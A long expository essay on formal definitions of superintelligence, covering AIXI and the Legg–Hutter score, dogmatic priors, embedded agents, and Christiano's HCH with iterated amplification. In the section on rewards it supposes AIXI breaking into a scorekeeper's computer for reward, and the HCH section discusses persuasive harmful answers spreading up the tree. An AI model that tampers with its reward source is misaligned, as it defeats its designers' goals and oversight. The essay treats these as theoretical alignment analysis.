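AIXI is best on average, but another agent may do better in any particular environment. Hutter uses two environments to show that this is unavoidable. In the first, going left leads to "heaven", with maximum reward forever, and going right leads to "hell", with none. In the second, the directions are swapped. The first action determines all later reward, so no agent can do well in both. If the first environment has complexity 2, the second has complexity 5, and the total reward in heaven is 1, the best policy is to go left, which scores 0.25. Going right scores 0.031, and no policy can get the sum of the two, 0.281.

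Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if it turns out badly. In one of their examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps a note by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth round, any sensible player would say "Yes" again, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

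AIXI is also Pareto optimal, a weaker property meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This follows from the result about averages, since such a policy would have a higher average score than AIXI.

Guarantees about the speed of learning are much weaker for agents than for predictors. In a deterministic sequence printed by an N-bit program, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than N wrong guesses. But an agent might face a lock that opens for only one of 2^20 codes. Each failure rules out only one code, so whatever order the agent tries them in, some lock would take over a million failures to open. The agent can learn this slowly because it sees only the result of the action it took, whereas a predictor sees the right answer after every mistake. AIXI's forecasts can therefore become accurate for the actions it keeps taking and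 remain wrong about the ones it has abandoned.

Legg and Hutter wrote that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. This claim is too strong, given Orseau's result. In Hutter's 2012 account, only a variant of AIXI has this property. The variant uses a mixture limited to a class of environments for which a single policy eventually does well in all of them, such as environments where every mistake is reversible.

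A specialised system may also beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set of tasks broadens, provided AIXI has had the same training data.

### A standard, a procedure and the word "intelligence"

The Legg–Hutter score measures how well an agent performs without specifying how the agent should choose its actions. The AIXI equation has the form of a procedure for choosing actions, but no computer can carry it out. Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

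The score was derived from work on AIXI, so AIXI's place at the top of the scale is not independent evidence that either definition is right. After AIXI was defined, Hutter defined an ordering in which one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward in the mixture is at least as high after every possible history. Legg and Hutter then derived the score from that ordering. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, describes this as turning the problem around: if AIXI is optimally intelligent, the theory behind it should also provide a measure of intelligence.

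The case for calling the result "intelligence" therefore rests on informal definitions of the word. Legg and Hutter started with ten, mostly by psychologists. Alfred Binet, for example, wrote about adapting oneself to circumstances, and David Wechsler about acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Legg and Hutter found that all ten involve an individual interacting with an environment, a goal, and enough uncertainty that the individual must learn. They summarized these elements as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the formula, V measures success at the goal, and the sum over μ covers the wide range of environments. The weights add a preference for simple explanations, which the informal definitions mostly leave unstated.

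Other definitions of intelligence list specific abilities. One, from a statement signed by 52 experts, includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter reply that these abilities matter because they help an agent reach its goals. An agent that lacked one of them would lose reward in some environments, which would lower its score even though the definition doesn't list that ability.

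This is a good answer to the charge that the formula leaves out reasoning or planning. The agreement among the ten definitions is less impressive, because Legg and Hutter grouped them for their similarity. Some other definitions did not fit theirs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter rejected the reference to resources, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their score therefore ignores how much computation an agent uses. If it counted computation, AIXI, which needs an unlimited amount, could hardly come first.

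## Is the definition objective, and is it a definition of intelligence?

AIXI ranks first on the Legg–Hutter scale only if the agent and the scale use the same universal machine, and the theory doesn't determine which machine that should be. Critics also question which worlds the scale includes, its reliance on rewards, and AIXI's separation from the world it acts in. The choice of machine is the most damaging of these problems because almost any agent can rank first under some choice.

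### Changing the machine changes the ranking

In the earlier scoring example, agent X beat agent Y by 0.228 to 0.156. X did well in an environment of complexity 2, and Y was perfect in one of complexity 5. A different machine could swap the two complexities. X would then score 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.053, and Y would score 0.03125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.266. Y's score would be five times X's, even though neither agent had changed.

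The invariance theorem limits how much complexity can change with the choice of reference machine, but this limit helps prediction far more than it helps the score. A predictor eventually sees enough data to outweigh the difference. The score uses the weights directly, so a difference of c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^c. With a 10-bit interpreter, a weight can change by a factor of 1,024, while the score runs only from 0 to 1.

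Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the choice of machine can be. For any computable policy, however poor, there is a possible world that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. This world belongs to AIXI's own class of hypotheses, so a universal prior can give it nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

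Suppose the threatening world has 99% of the weight and the usual mixture has 1%. Under the usual mixture, the policy's expected reward is 0.3 of the maximum. It is the same in the threatening world, which punishes only departures from the policy, so obeying is worth 0.3. A departure earns nothing in the threatening world and at most 1 under the usual mixture, so it is worth at most 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys until the policy's expected reward falls to about 0.01.

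More experience doesn't help, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions as long as AIXI obeys, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight between them. AIXI could learn that the threat is empty only by disobeying, and it has no reason to take that risk.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail even at simple tasks. If an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of 1/3. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows that policy and does worse than random guessing. AIXI avoids this problem if it cares only about the next reward, because a threat about the future then doesn't affect its choices.

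An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score as close as we like to the bottom of a scale built on another. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a machine that puts it as close as we like to the top. Another construction gives all agents the same score. If the agent has two possible actions and a lifetime of m cycles, the machine can read the first m bits of each program as a secret key that determines which actions to flip. Since the key is random, every policy has the same expected reward.

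AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever machine is used, but so is every other policy. Suppose a rival does better than some policy in one world. The two must then act differently after some history. A program can define another world that reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the policy's action and no reward if it takes any other. The rival does worse in that world, so it doesn't match the policy in every world. The same argument applies to an agent that never does anything.

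### Can anyone choose the machine fairly?

These machines are contrived. The one with the secret key, for example, has no program of m bits or fewer, and nobody would choose it. The proofs do not show that an ordinary programming language would cause the same problem, but no one has proved that it wouldn't, and attempts to define a "natural" machine have failed so far.

One idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. The dogmatic machine comes close to passing this test. When the threshold for disobedience is 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The standard machine's interpreter for the dogmatic machine has to describe the policy, so it is also short if the policy is simple. The test also requires choosing a standard machine, so it only replaces one choice of machine with another.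 In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely, and looking for each machine's long-run share. He proved that no stable shares exist.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a different reference machine, the environment itself, which it treats as a universal computer that runs the agent. This would settle the choice of machine if we knew which environment the agent was in. But AIXI isn't given that information, and a score that averages over many environments would need a different machine for each.

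For prediction, the better reply is that the choice of universal Turing machine matters less as data accumulate. This is true even of a dogmatic AIXI's forecasts of what happens when it follows its own policy, but not of its forecasts about actions it never takes. Good decisions depend on both kinds of forecast.

### Optimality in the long run

Another response is to drop the requirement of the highest average and ask only that an agent eventually act as well as possible. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that Thompson sampling meets this standard. The agent repeatedly draws an environment from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one for an "effective horizon", a period long enough to cover nearly all the reward it cares about. In every environment in the class, the gap between the agent's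 expected future reward and the highest achievable shrinks to zero on average. The class can include all computable environments, and the result holds for any prior that gives each of them some weight.

In the dogmatic example, the hypotheses without the threat have about 1% of the weight, so the agent acts on one of them about once in a hundred draws. Eventually it departs from the policy, and if it then receives any reward, it can rule out the threat permanently.

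Leike and Hutter had listed a stronger guarantee as impossible. It requires the gap to shrink to zero with probability one, not just on average. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that achieves it if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. This agent is more likely to begin an exploratory expedition when it expects to learn more from it. The paper leaves open whether any agent can achieve the guarantee with an unbounded horizon.

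These guarantees are objective, but they are poor definitions of intelligence. They compare the agent with the best it can still do from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once nothing it does makes any difference. Leike and colleagues could bound the total reward lost only for environments where agents can recover from mistakes. The guarantees also don't remove the danger of endless exploration that Cohen and colleagues identified, which is that the agent can end up destroyed, or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself. Finally, they set no time by which the agent must become optimal, so they can't rank two agents after any finite amount of experience.

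The objective part of the theory is therefore mostly about prediction. For action, AIXI and the score form a family of definitions, one for each machine. Leike and Hutter accept this and call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

### Which worlds should count?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the average over all computable environments might be the wrong standard. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to judge agents across a wide range of environments but reject giving greater weight to simpler ones. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely to be real. They argue that scientists find simplicity and complexity together, as when particles form galaxies and chips form the internet.

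This last argument is weak against Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can produce a very intricate world. Any set of weights must also favour some worlds, because infinitely many worlds can't all have equal weight. But neither point shows that the real world has a short program on any particular machine. Using these weights is a bet that it does, and Dominitz and Manski are right that appealing to Occam's razor doesn't prove the bet will succeed.

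They also point out that averaging is only one way to choose under uncertainty. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. The minimax-regret rule picks the one whose largest shortfall from the best possible result is smallest. With the original complexities, the score puts X ahead of Y, but the other two rules prefer Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the complexity-2 environment | 0.9 | 0.5 |
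| Reward in the complexity-5 environment | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Legg–Hutter score | **0.228** | 0.156 |
| Worst reward | 0.1 | **0.5** |
| Largest regret, compared with the other agent | 0.9 | **0.4** |

However, neither alternative can distinguish between agents unless someone first narrows the set of computable worlds. One of those worlds never gives any reward, so every agent has a worst case of zero. For any agent whose first action is fixed, there is also a world where that action leads to no reward forever and any other action leads to maximum reward forever, so the largest regret is always 1.

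Dominitz and Manski think intelligence lies in that narrowing. To them, an intelligent decision maker specifies a realistic set of possibilities, without assuming things that lack good evidence or ignoring what is known. They concede that this moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic". Their definition is much less exact than the one they criticise, but it describes a skill that the Legg–Hutter score presupposes.

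They are mainly concerned with questions that more data of the same kind can't answer. Suppose two thirds of households reply to a survey, and 60% of those say yes. If nothing is known about the rest, the share of all households that would say yes could be anywhere from 40% to 73%. Surveying ten times as many households at the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range. A Bayesian mixture would still give a precise forecast, but the prior would determine where in the range it fell. The dogmatic prior relies on the same weakness, since hypotheses that agree on everything observed keep their relative weights.

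Genewein and colleagues reply to the worry about relevance by suggesting that the tasks could be limited to those of current and future human interest. A hard limit would exclude all other tasks, and many of AIXI's guarantees would no longer hold. A soft limit would keep every task but give the relevant ones more weight, for example by choosing a different universal machine. They suggest that developers might do this in practice by training on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

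For prediction, the soft version adds little loss. Suppose a predictor gives 99% of its weight to a model of the tasks people care about and 1% to the full universal mixture. On any data, its total log loss exceeds that of the universal mixture by at most log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits. But the reply presents the freedom to choose a machine as an advantage, and that freedom made the score subjective in the first place. A score weighted towards human interests may be more useful, but it has to include somebody's judgement of what those interests are.

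### Does a reward capture a goal?

The score measures success by a reward that comes from outside the agent. Leike and Hutter note that, as a result, a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one. An agent that minimises its reward has to predict and plan as well as AIXI does, and replacing each reward r with 1 − r would turn it into a maximiser. Yet it gets the lowest possible score, below an agent that acts at random. A brilliant agent that ignored the reward and pursued its own project could get a mediocre score. The formula therefore measures the ability to obtain reward only in agents that are trying to obtain it.

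Legg and Hutter could answer that nobody can measure success without first defining it. Decision theorists likewise take the decision maker's preferences as given, as Dominitz and Manski explain, without asking whether they are sensible or ethical. The score also covers every computable rule for giving rewards, so an agent can't do well by being good at a single goal. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a measure of competence at assigned goals, but it doesn't explain what it is for an agent to have goals of its own.

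A reward also does not always match the designer's goal. The AIXI equation adds up reward signals, and in a chess match the signal is only a report that the agent has won. If AIXI expected more reward from breaking into the scorekeeper's computer than from playing well, it would break in, and that would be the intelligent choice by the formula's standard.

A reward that is a single number also cannot express some preferences. For example, someone might not give up even a tiny chance of saving a life for any amount of money. If saving a life is worth 1 and a sum of money 0.001, an agent that maximises expected reward will take the money over a one-in-a-million chance of saving the life. Raising the value of a life only lowers the probability at which the agent switches to the money. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) cites work on such tasks, whose rewards real numbers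 cannot represent.

Bennett replaces the reward with a yes-or-no label for whether each past decision was good enough. Outcomes no longer have to be put on a single numerical scale, but the difference between an adequate decision and an excellent one is lost. Bennett assumes that basic urges such as hunger and pleasure supply the labels, and leaves aside how an agent works out which decision led to which experience. Goals then come from the agent's body instead of an outside signal, which is closer to how animals work, but the theory still takes them as given.

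### An agent outside its own model

AIXI considers only worlds that a program could produce, or at least approximate from below. AIXI itself is not computable in this way, so none of its hypotheses accurately describes a world that contains itself or a second AIXI. It treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world.

This matters because the convergence theorem requires the true world to have some weight in the mixture, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Someone who believes a coin must land heads either five or nine times in ten will never learn that it lands heads seven times in ten. Two AIXIs playing a game against each other have a similar problem, because neither one's mixture includes the other.

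Extending the lists doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we add the first player's policy to the second player's list. The second player's forecasts change, and so does its best policy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding it there changes the first player's policy. To stop the cycle, we need a class of hypotheses rich enough to contain the agents that reason about it.

A program that tries to predict its own output can also run into a version of the liar paradox. For example, suppose a program queries a perfect predictor about whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0. If the program prints 0 when the answer is yes and 1 when the answer is no, then either answer is wrong.

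In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the contradiction by letting the predictor answer at random in borderline cases. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than p?", where the program may call the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. For the liar program, the oracle answers yes exactly half the time, so the program prints 1 exactly half the time and there is no contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can follow these rules consistently for all programs at once.

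With such an oracle, an agent like AIXI becomes a program that consults the oracle, so a class of such programs can include the agent. Later work used this to give agents accurate hypotheses about each other, but the agents still treated themselves as separate from the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues removed that separation. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. When several of these agents interact in a world that the oracle can describe, their predictions about each other become accurate.

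Such an agent can also treat its own choices as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes the other's choice as fixed always does better by defecting, so the copies end up with 1 each. An embedded agent that knows it is facing its copy expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. The universal prior supports this reasoning, because a universe that uses the same code for two agents has a shorter program than one that needs separate code for each.

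This answers the charge that an ideal agent can't coherently model itself or its equals, but it makes strong assumptions:

- **A shared oracle.** All the agents must consult the same oracle, so their agreement is partly worked out in advance. Real agents that meet for the first time have no such device.
- **Unlimited computation.** The agents and the worlds they consider are still uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they don't know how gracefully performance would decline.
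- **Arbitrary choices.** A reflective oracle decides arbitrarily how to treat programs that never print anything. Meulemans and colleagues offer a second kind of oracle that avoids this, but it limits how many questions a program can ask before each bit of output, so their agents can only approximate ideal planning. It is also unclear whether each prior determines just one such oracle.

The theory still depends on the choice of universal machine, and embedding may make dogmatic beliefs worse. An ordinary AIXI can believe that the world will punish a departure from its policy. An embedded agent can also believe that only agents in terrible universes would depart from it, so that even considering a departure is evidence of being in one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response.

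### Removing the split between agent and world

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) argues that the dependence on a machine and the separation of agent from world are the same problem, which it calls "computational dualism" after Descartes's separation of mind and body. AIXI resembles a mind connected to reality only through an interpreter. If f₁ is the mind, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world, success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), so nobody can say how good f₁ is without specifying f₂.

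Bennett's alternative makes the agent part of the world and uses the universe as the interpreter. Someone who solves a sum with pen and paper, for example, does some of the thinking outside the head. Bennett therefore models tasks rather than a separate agent and environment. Each task combines a goal with the part of the world that matters for it.

Bennett therefore wants the agent to choose, from the models that fit past examples, the "weakest", meaning the one it could use to complete the most tasks. A pupil who has seen two sums could remember them in a table or learn the rule for addition. Both fit the examples, and the table may well be shorter, but the rule is weaker in Bennett's sense because it also works for other sums. A physical agent has only finitely many parts, so a computer could in principle find the weakest model, which removes the problem of computability.

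Bennett proves that, in this setting, choosing the weakest model is necessary and sufficient for optimal performance, and that choosing the shortest description is neither. In his experiments, choosing models by weakness also worked substantially better than choosing them by description length. These results are good evidence that short descriptions are not the only basis for generalising well.

The claim to objectivity is less convincing. Anyone who applies the theory to a real system must decide which of the system's physical parts and states to include, and different decisions can change which tasks the theory counts. Counting the tasks also weights them equally, so in Bennett's measure a task that nobody will ever face counts as much as one that comes up every day. Legg and Hutter instead give more weight to simple environments.

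## Can superintelligence be specified as a procedure built from human reasoning?

AIXI gets its goal from an outside reward, and Bennett's agents get theirs from bodily urges. Another kind of definition starts with a person, who already has goals and some judgement, and combines the thinking of many copies of that person. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed one in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016). Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it had plenty of problems but knew of no better way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

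### The recursion

Let H(Q, M) be the answer that a person gives to question Q in a fixed time, such as 15 minutes, with access to a machine M. HCH is a machine for which

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH) for every question Q.

HCH appears on both sides of this equation, so the equation alone doesn't tell anyone where to start. A version with limited depth does:

HCH₀(Q) = the person's answer without any help,

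HCH_d(Q) = H(Q, HCH_(d−1)), with at most b sub-questions.

This is an imperative specification, since anyone with enough copies of the person could carry it out. With b = 10 and d = 6, a full tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10^6 = 1,111,111 human-steps, where one step is one person dealing with one question. At 15 minutes each, that is about 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work. Nine tenths of the steps are at the bottom of the tree, where people answer without help.

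A multiplication problem shows how the levels fit together. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research non-profit that studied such schemes, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The person at the top might ask three copies for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. The first copy asks two more copies for 3 × 5000 and 3 × 19, gets 15,000 and 57, adds them, appends two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The other two return 250,950 and 5,019. The person at the top adds the three numbers and answers 1,761,669, without seeing how the copies worked them out.

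### Why it might exceed any person and keep human values

Organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of one person should be easier to organise than a team. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) makes this argument about copies of a trained model that help a person. The copies have no rival interests, and they can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel.

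A commenter on Christiano's post asked what a tree with ten levels, ten sub-questions per person and one day per step could achieve. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, if people could also pass around references to data too large to read, but said most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or 3 million person-years. Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence involves only hundreds of thousands of person-years, but their experts work on a problem for ten years, while each person in the tree works for at most a day.

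The argument about values is that nobody has to write them down as a reward, because the person whose values the system should follow combines the answers at every level. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. The person at the top asks about usefulness, cost and risks. The copy responsible for usefulness asks which groups of passengers each design serves badly, how much capacity it has, and how often it will break down. Whoever combines the answers has to decide how many delays are worth a given saving, and that decision depends on their values.

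Christiano didn't claim this would always work. A more guarded person is more likely to keep the system faithful to their interests but also makes it less capable, and Christiano left open whether a prudent person could make it both faithful and capable. The proposal also assumes that hard thinking can be split into short pieces, an idea known as factored cognition, and that errors do not multiply as answers move up the tree.

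### Training a network to imitate the tree

Nobody can assemble a million copies of Hugh, but a network might learn to imitate the tree one level at a time. This method is iterated amplification and distillation:

1. Train a model X₀ to answer as the person does alone.
2. Let the person answer new questions with help from copies of X₀. This is amplification.
3. Train a model X₁ to give those answers directly. This is distillation.
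4. Repeat with X₁ in place of X₀.

If the imitation were perfect, X_d would answer exactly as HCH_d does. As the researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), each round imitates a team whose assistants already imitate a smaller tree. An answer from the tree with b = 10 and d = 6 takes up to 1,111,111 human-steps, while a training example for X₆ takes one human-step and ten calls to X₅. In practice, each model copies its target imperfectly, and its mistakes carry over into the next target. Christiano pointed out that a system trained this way also can't be more capable than the learning method behind it.

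Christiano and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on five small algorithmic tasks:

- apply a shuffle of 64 items to one item up to 63 times;
- find the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables;
- add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern;
- find the distance between two points in a network;
- find the label attached to the group that contains a given point.

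A hand-written algorithm stood in for the person. To find where an item lands after 12 shuffles, for example, it first found where the item lands after 6, and then where the item in that position lands after 6 more. A second network learned to imitate this splitting and combining, so the researchers rarely had to call the algorithm. The main network started with random answers, learned the easiest questions first, and then learned harder ones from answers built from its own answers to easier questions. The researchers never gave it correct answers to the full questions, although the algorithm could look up basic facts such as the effect of a single shuffle.

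The network learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written algorithm, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. Throughout training, accuracy was a little lower on questions that needed deeper recursion, because each answer depended on several others. The experiment showed that a network can learn from targets that change as it improves. It didn't test whether people can split up real problems, because the researchers had chosen tasks with known decompositions.

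### Does hard thinking split into short pieces?

Ought (2020) tested this with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it, and supported the claim with short quotations, sometimes grouped under sub-claims. A second expert chose quotations as rebuttals. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument, and the system accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid.

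Judges did no better than chance when they saw no argument. The system classified 65% of 49 claims correctly with quotations alone, and 69% with sub-claims. But Ought chose the acceptance thresholds after seeing the data, and other reasonable thresholds gave between 55% and 67% for the version with sub-claims.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The review called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The clues to this were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could convey them. In other cases, a whole paragraph conveyed the reviewer's opinion, but no single sentence stated it. Ought expected larger trees to help, but the experiment went no deeper than two levels.

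Much expertise may have no useful breakdown into 15-minute questions. A doctor's sense that a patient looks ill, or a mathematician's sense that an approach is promising, comes from years of practice. The commenter who had asked Christiano about the ten-level tree objected to his estimate, arguing that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

Christiano and colleagues' partial reply is that the trained network can develop its own intuition instead of reasoning in pieces, because it learns only from the answers, not from the steps that produced them. Splitting a question only has to improve the answers slightly for the next round of training to improve the network. If splitting doesn't help at all, the improvement stops.

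*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that any computable problem can be split recursively into pieces that each need very little working memory. For a computation of T steps, each piece needs room for the input plus a number of symbols proportional to log T. The theorem doesn't settle whether superintelligence can be specified as a procedure built from human reasoning, because the depth of the recursion can grow exponentially with the size of this working memory, and six or ten levels are far too few. It also splits up the steps of an algorithm that somebody already has, so it doesn't help anyone find a new idea.

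Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a method that stores long texts outside the model and lets the model write code that calls other models on parts of them. On a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but not call other models, and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 with one, two and three levels of calls. On questions about computer code, the score rose from 58 to 66 at two levels and fell back to 58 at three.

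Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the method with two other models on a related test, and both scored lower with two levels of recursion than with one. DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1 to 33.7 and Kimi K2 from 60 to 55, while Kimi K2 without recursion scored 86.6. Each condition had only 20 questions, so the drops between one and two levels amount to a question or two. The slowdown is clearer, with DeepSeek's average time on a simple search task rising from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 344.5 with two levels. Recursion seems to help when a text is too long or intricate for one model to handle at once, and can hurt when it isn't. These tests mostly involve reading long texts, which are easy to divide, so they are weak evidence about scientific discovery.

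### Do errors multiply?

If each person in the tree of 1,111,111 steps is right 99% of the time, we should expect about 11,000 mistakes. Ought warns that one person's bad answer can make every answer above it wrong unless the people who use it are careful. Even if they are, a mistake by the person at the top can make the final answer wrong.

Voting can prevent most of this. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask the same question repeatedly until one answer leads by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the winner is right with probability

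1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the winning answer is wrong about once in 96 million questions. The whole tree then has a 99% chance of having no mistakes, and takes about four times as much computation.

Meyerson and colleagues used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have ruined it. GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, chose each move in a separate call, given only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, accepted a move only once it had a three-vote lead, and made no mistakes. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment tested only whether the system could carry out a plan. In early experiments, models split up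 large multiplications themselves, which the researchers call promising.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If 60% of Hugh's copies fall for the same fallacy, requiring a lead of four votes would raise the chance of a wrong answer from 60% to 84%. A tree built from one person is especially prone to shared errors because every copy has the same blind spots. Rewording the questions or using several people would make these errors less likely, though using several people would also change whose judgement the procedure defines.

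### Harmful answers inside the tree

Some wrong answers are also persuasive. The same commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it, so that it spreads to the top. A copy might also return a clever argument for a harmful policy, and the next copy might lack the time or context to find the flaw. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses when errors die out as results pass through a network, but its theory assumes that local checks are sound. It excludes debates, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong, as they can be in HCH.

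Ought suggests hiding dangerous material behind pointers, which are labels that stand for data without displaying it. One copy could then examine a message a few words at a time without anyone reading the whole. People could also inspect a record of the tree for failures that no single person would notice, but Ought concedes that understanding such a large record may require the ability that the tree is supposed to provide.

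With pointers, each person could carry out a single step of a universal Turing machine, so the tree could run any program. This makes HCH extremely powerful in principle, but it weakens the argument about values. If the tree runs an AI system that nobody in it understands, the answer reflects that system's goals, even though people performed every step. Keeping human values in the tree requires ruling out such strategies, which may make HCH less powerful.

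### More than one solution

The equation for unlimited HCH may not determine an answer. If Hugh passes a question on unchanged and repeats the reply, every possible answer satisfies the equation. If he asks the machine whether it will answer yes and then gives the opposite answer, no fixed answer satisfies it. A machine that answers yes with probability 1/2 still does, as with the liar program and the reflective oracle.

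The commenter who imagined the "universal answer" also raised the problem of multiple solutions, and Christiano agreed that HCH isn't unique if the chain of questions never ends. He wouldn't count on a training method to avoid the bad solutions, and thought researchers would have to rule them out. One remedy is for Hugh to ask only questions simpler than the one he received. Ought's version gives each question a budget of human-steps, which whoever splits the question must divide among the subquestions.

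HCH_d avoids the problem because each level depends only on the one below. If the person's response to each situation is fixed, there is exactly one answer. But HCH_d requires an arbitrary choice of depth, number of sub-questions and time per step, much as AIXI's equation requires an arbitrary lifetime.

### Comparison with AIXI

| | AIXI | HCH |
|---|---|---|
| What is defined exactly | The prior, learning and planning, once someone chooses a universal machine and a horizon | Who may ask whom, and how answers return, once someone chooses a person and the limits |
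| What stays a black box | The source of the reward | The person |
| What could be run | Only approximations | Small trees with different people in place of copies, and larger ones with trained imitators |

The definition depends on an unspecified human, which is a much bigger gap than AIXI's open choice of universal machine. Each universal machine is fully specified, and a Solomonoff predictor's forecasts eventually become accurate with any of them. But nobody has a complete description of how any person would respond to every question, and two people with different values may still disagree no matter how deep their trees are.

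AIXI also has a proof that it gets the highest possible score on its own scale, and HCH has no comparable theorem. In the comments on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth notes that it is unclear whether any person with an hour per question would produce a superintelligent HCH, and that this depends on factored cognition. HCH therefore defines what a person's reasoning could become under certain rules, and whether the result is superintelligent is an empirical question.

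The advantage of HCH_d is that people can start to run it. Given Hugh's responses, it finishes in a finite number of steps, while AIXI would need to search through programs that never halt. But even six levels are impractical to run with people, so any large version would depend on how accurately a network imitates the levels below it.

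## Can any program that runs come close to the ideal?

A real computer can't finish the search through programs that Solomonoff induction and AIXI call for, but it can start the search and stop early. How useful the partial result is depends on whether we want M, forecasts based on M, or AIXI's choices, because these are uncomputable to different degrees.

### Approaching M from below

M(x) is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over every program whose output begins with x, so calculating it exactly requires knowing which programs ever print x. A program that has run silently for a billion steps might print x on the next step or never print anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, and the same is true of whether it will ever print x.

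Running programs still gives part of the sum. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ) each time one finishes printing x. Suppose a 3-bit program prints x at step 10 and a 6-bit program prints it at step 1,000. The estimate rises from 0 to 0.125 and then to 0.141. It never falls, and it converges to M(x). But if a 2-bit program is still running and hasn't printed x, it may do so later, raising the estimate to 0.391, or it may never do so. Each estimate is therefore a lower bound on M(x), but running the programs longer never yields upper bounds that converge to M(x).

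No program, however clever, can compute M. If one could, another program could use it to print an endless sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one more likely under M. A predictor using M would guess every bit wrong. That is impossible, because such a predictor makes fewer than N wrong guesses on any sequence printed by an N-bit program.

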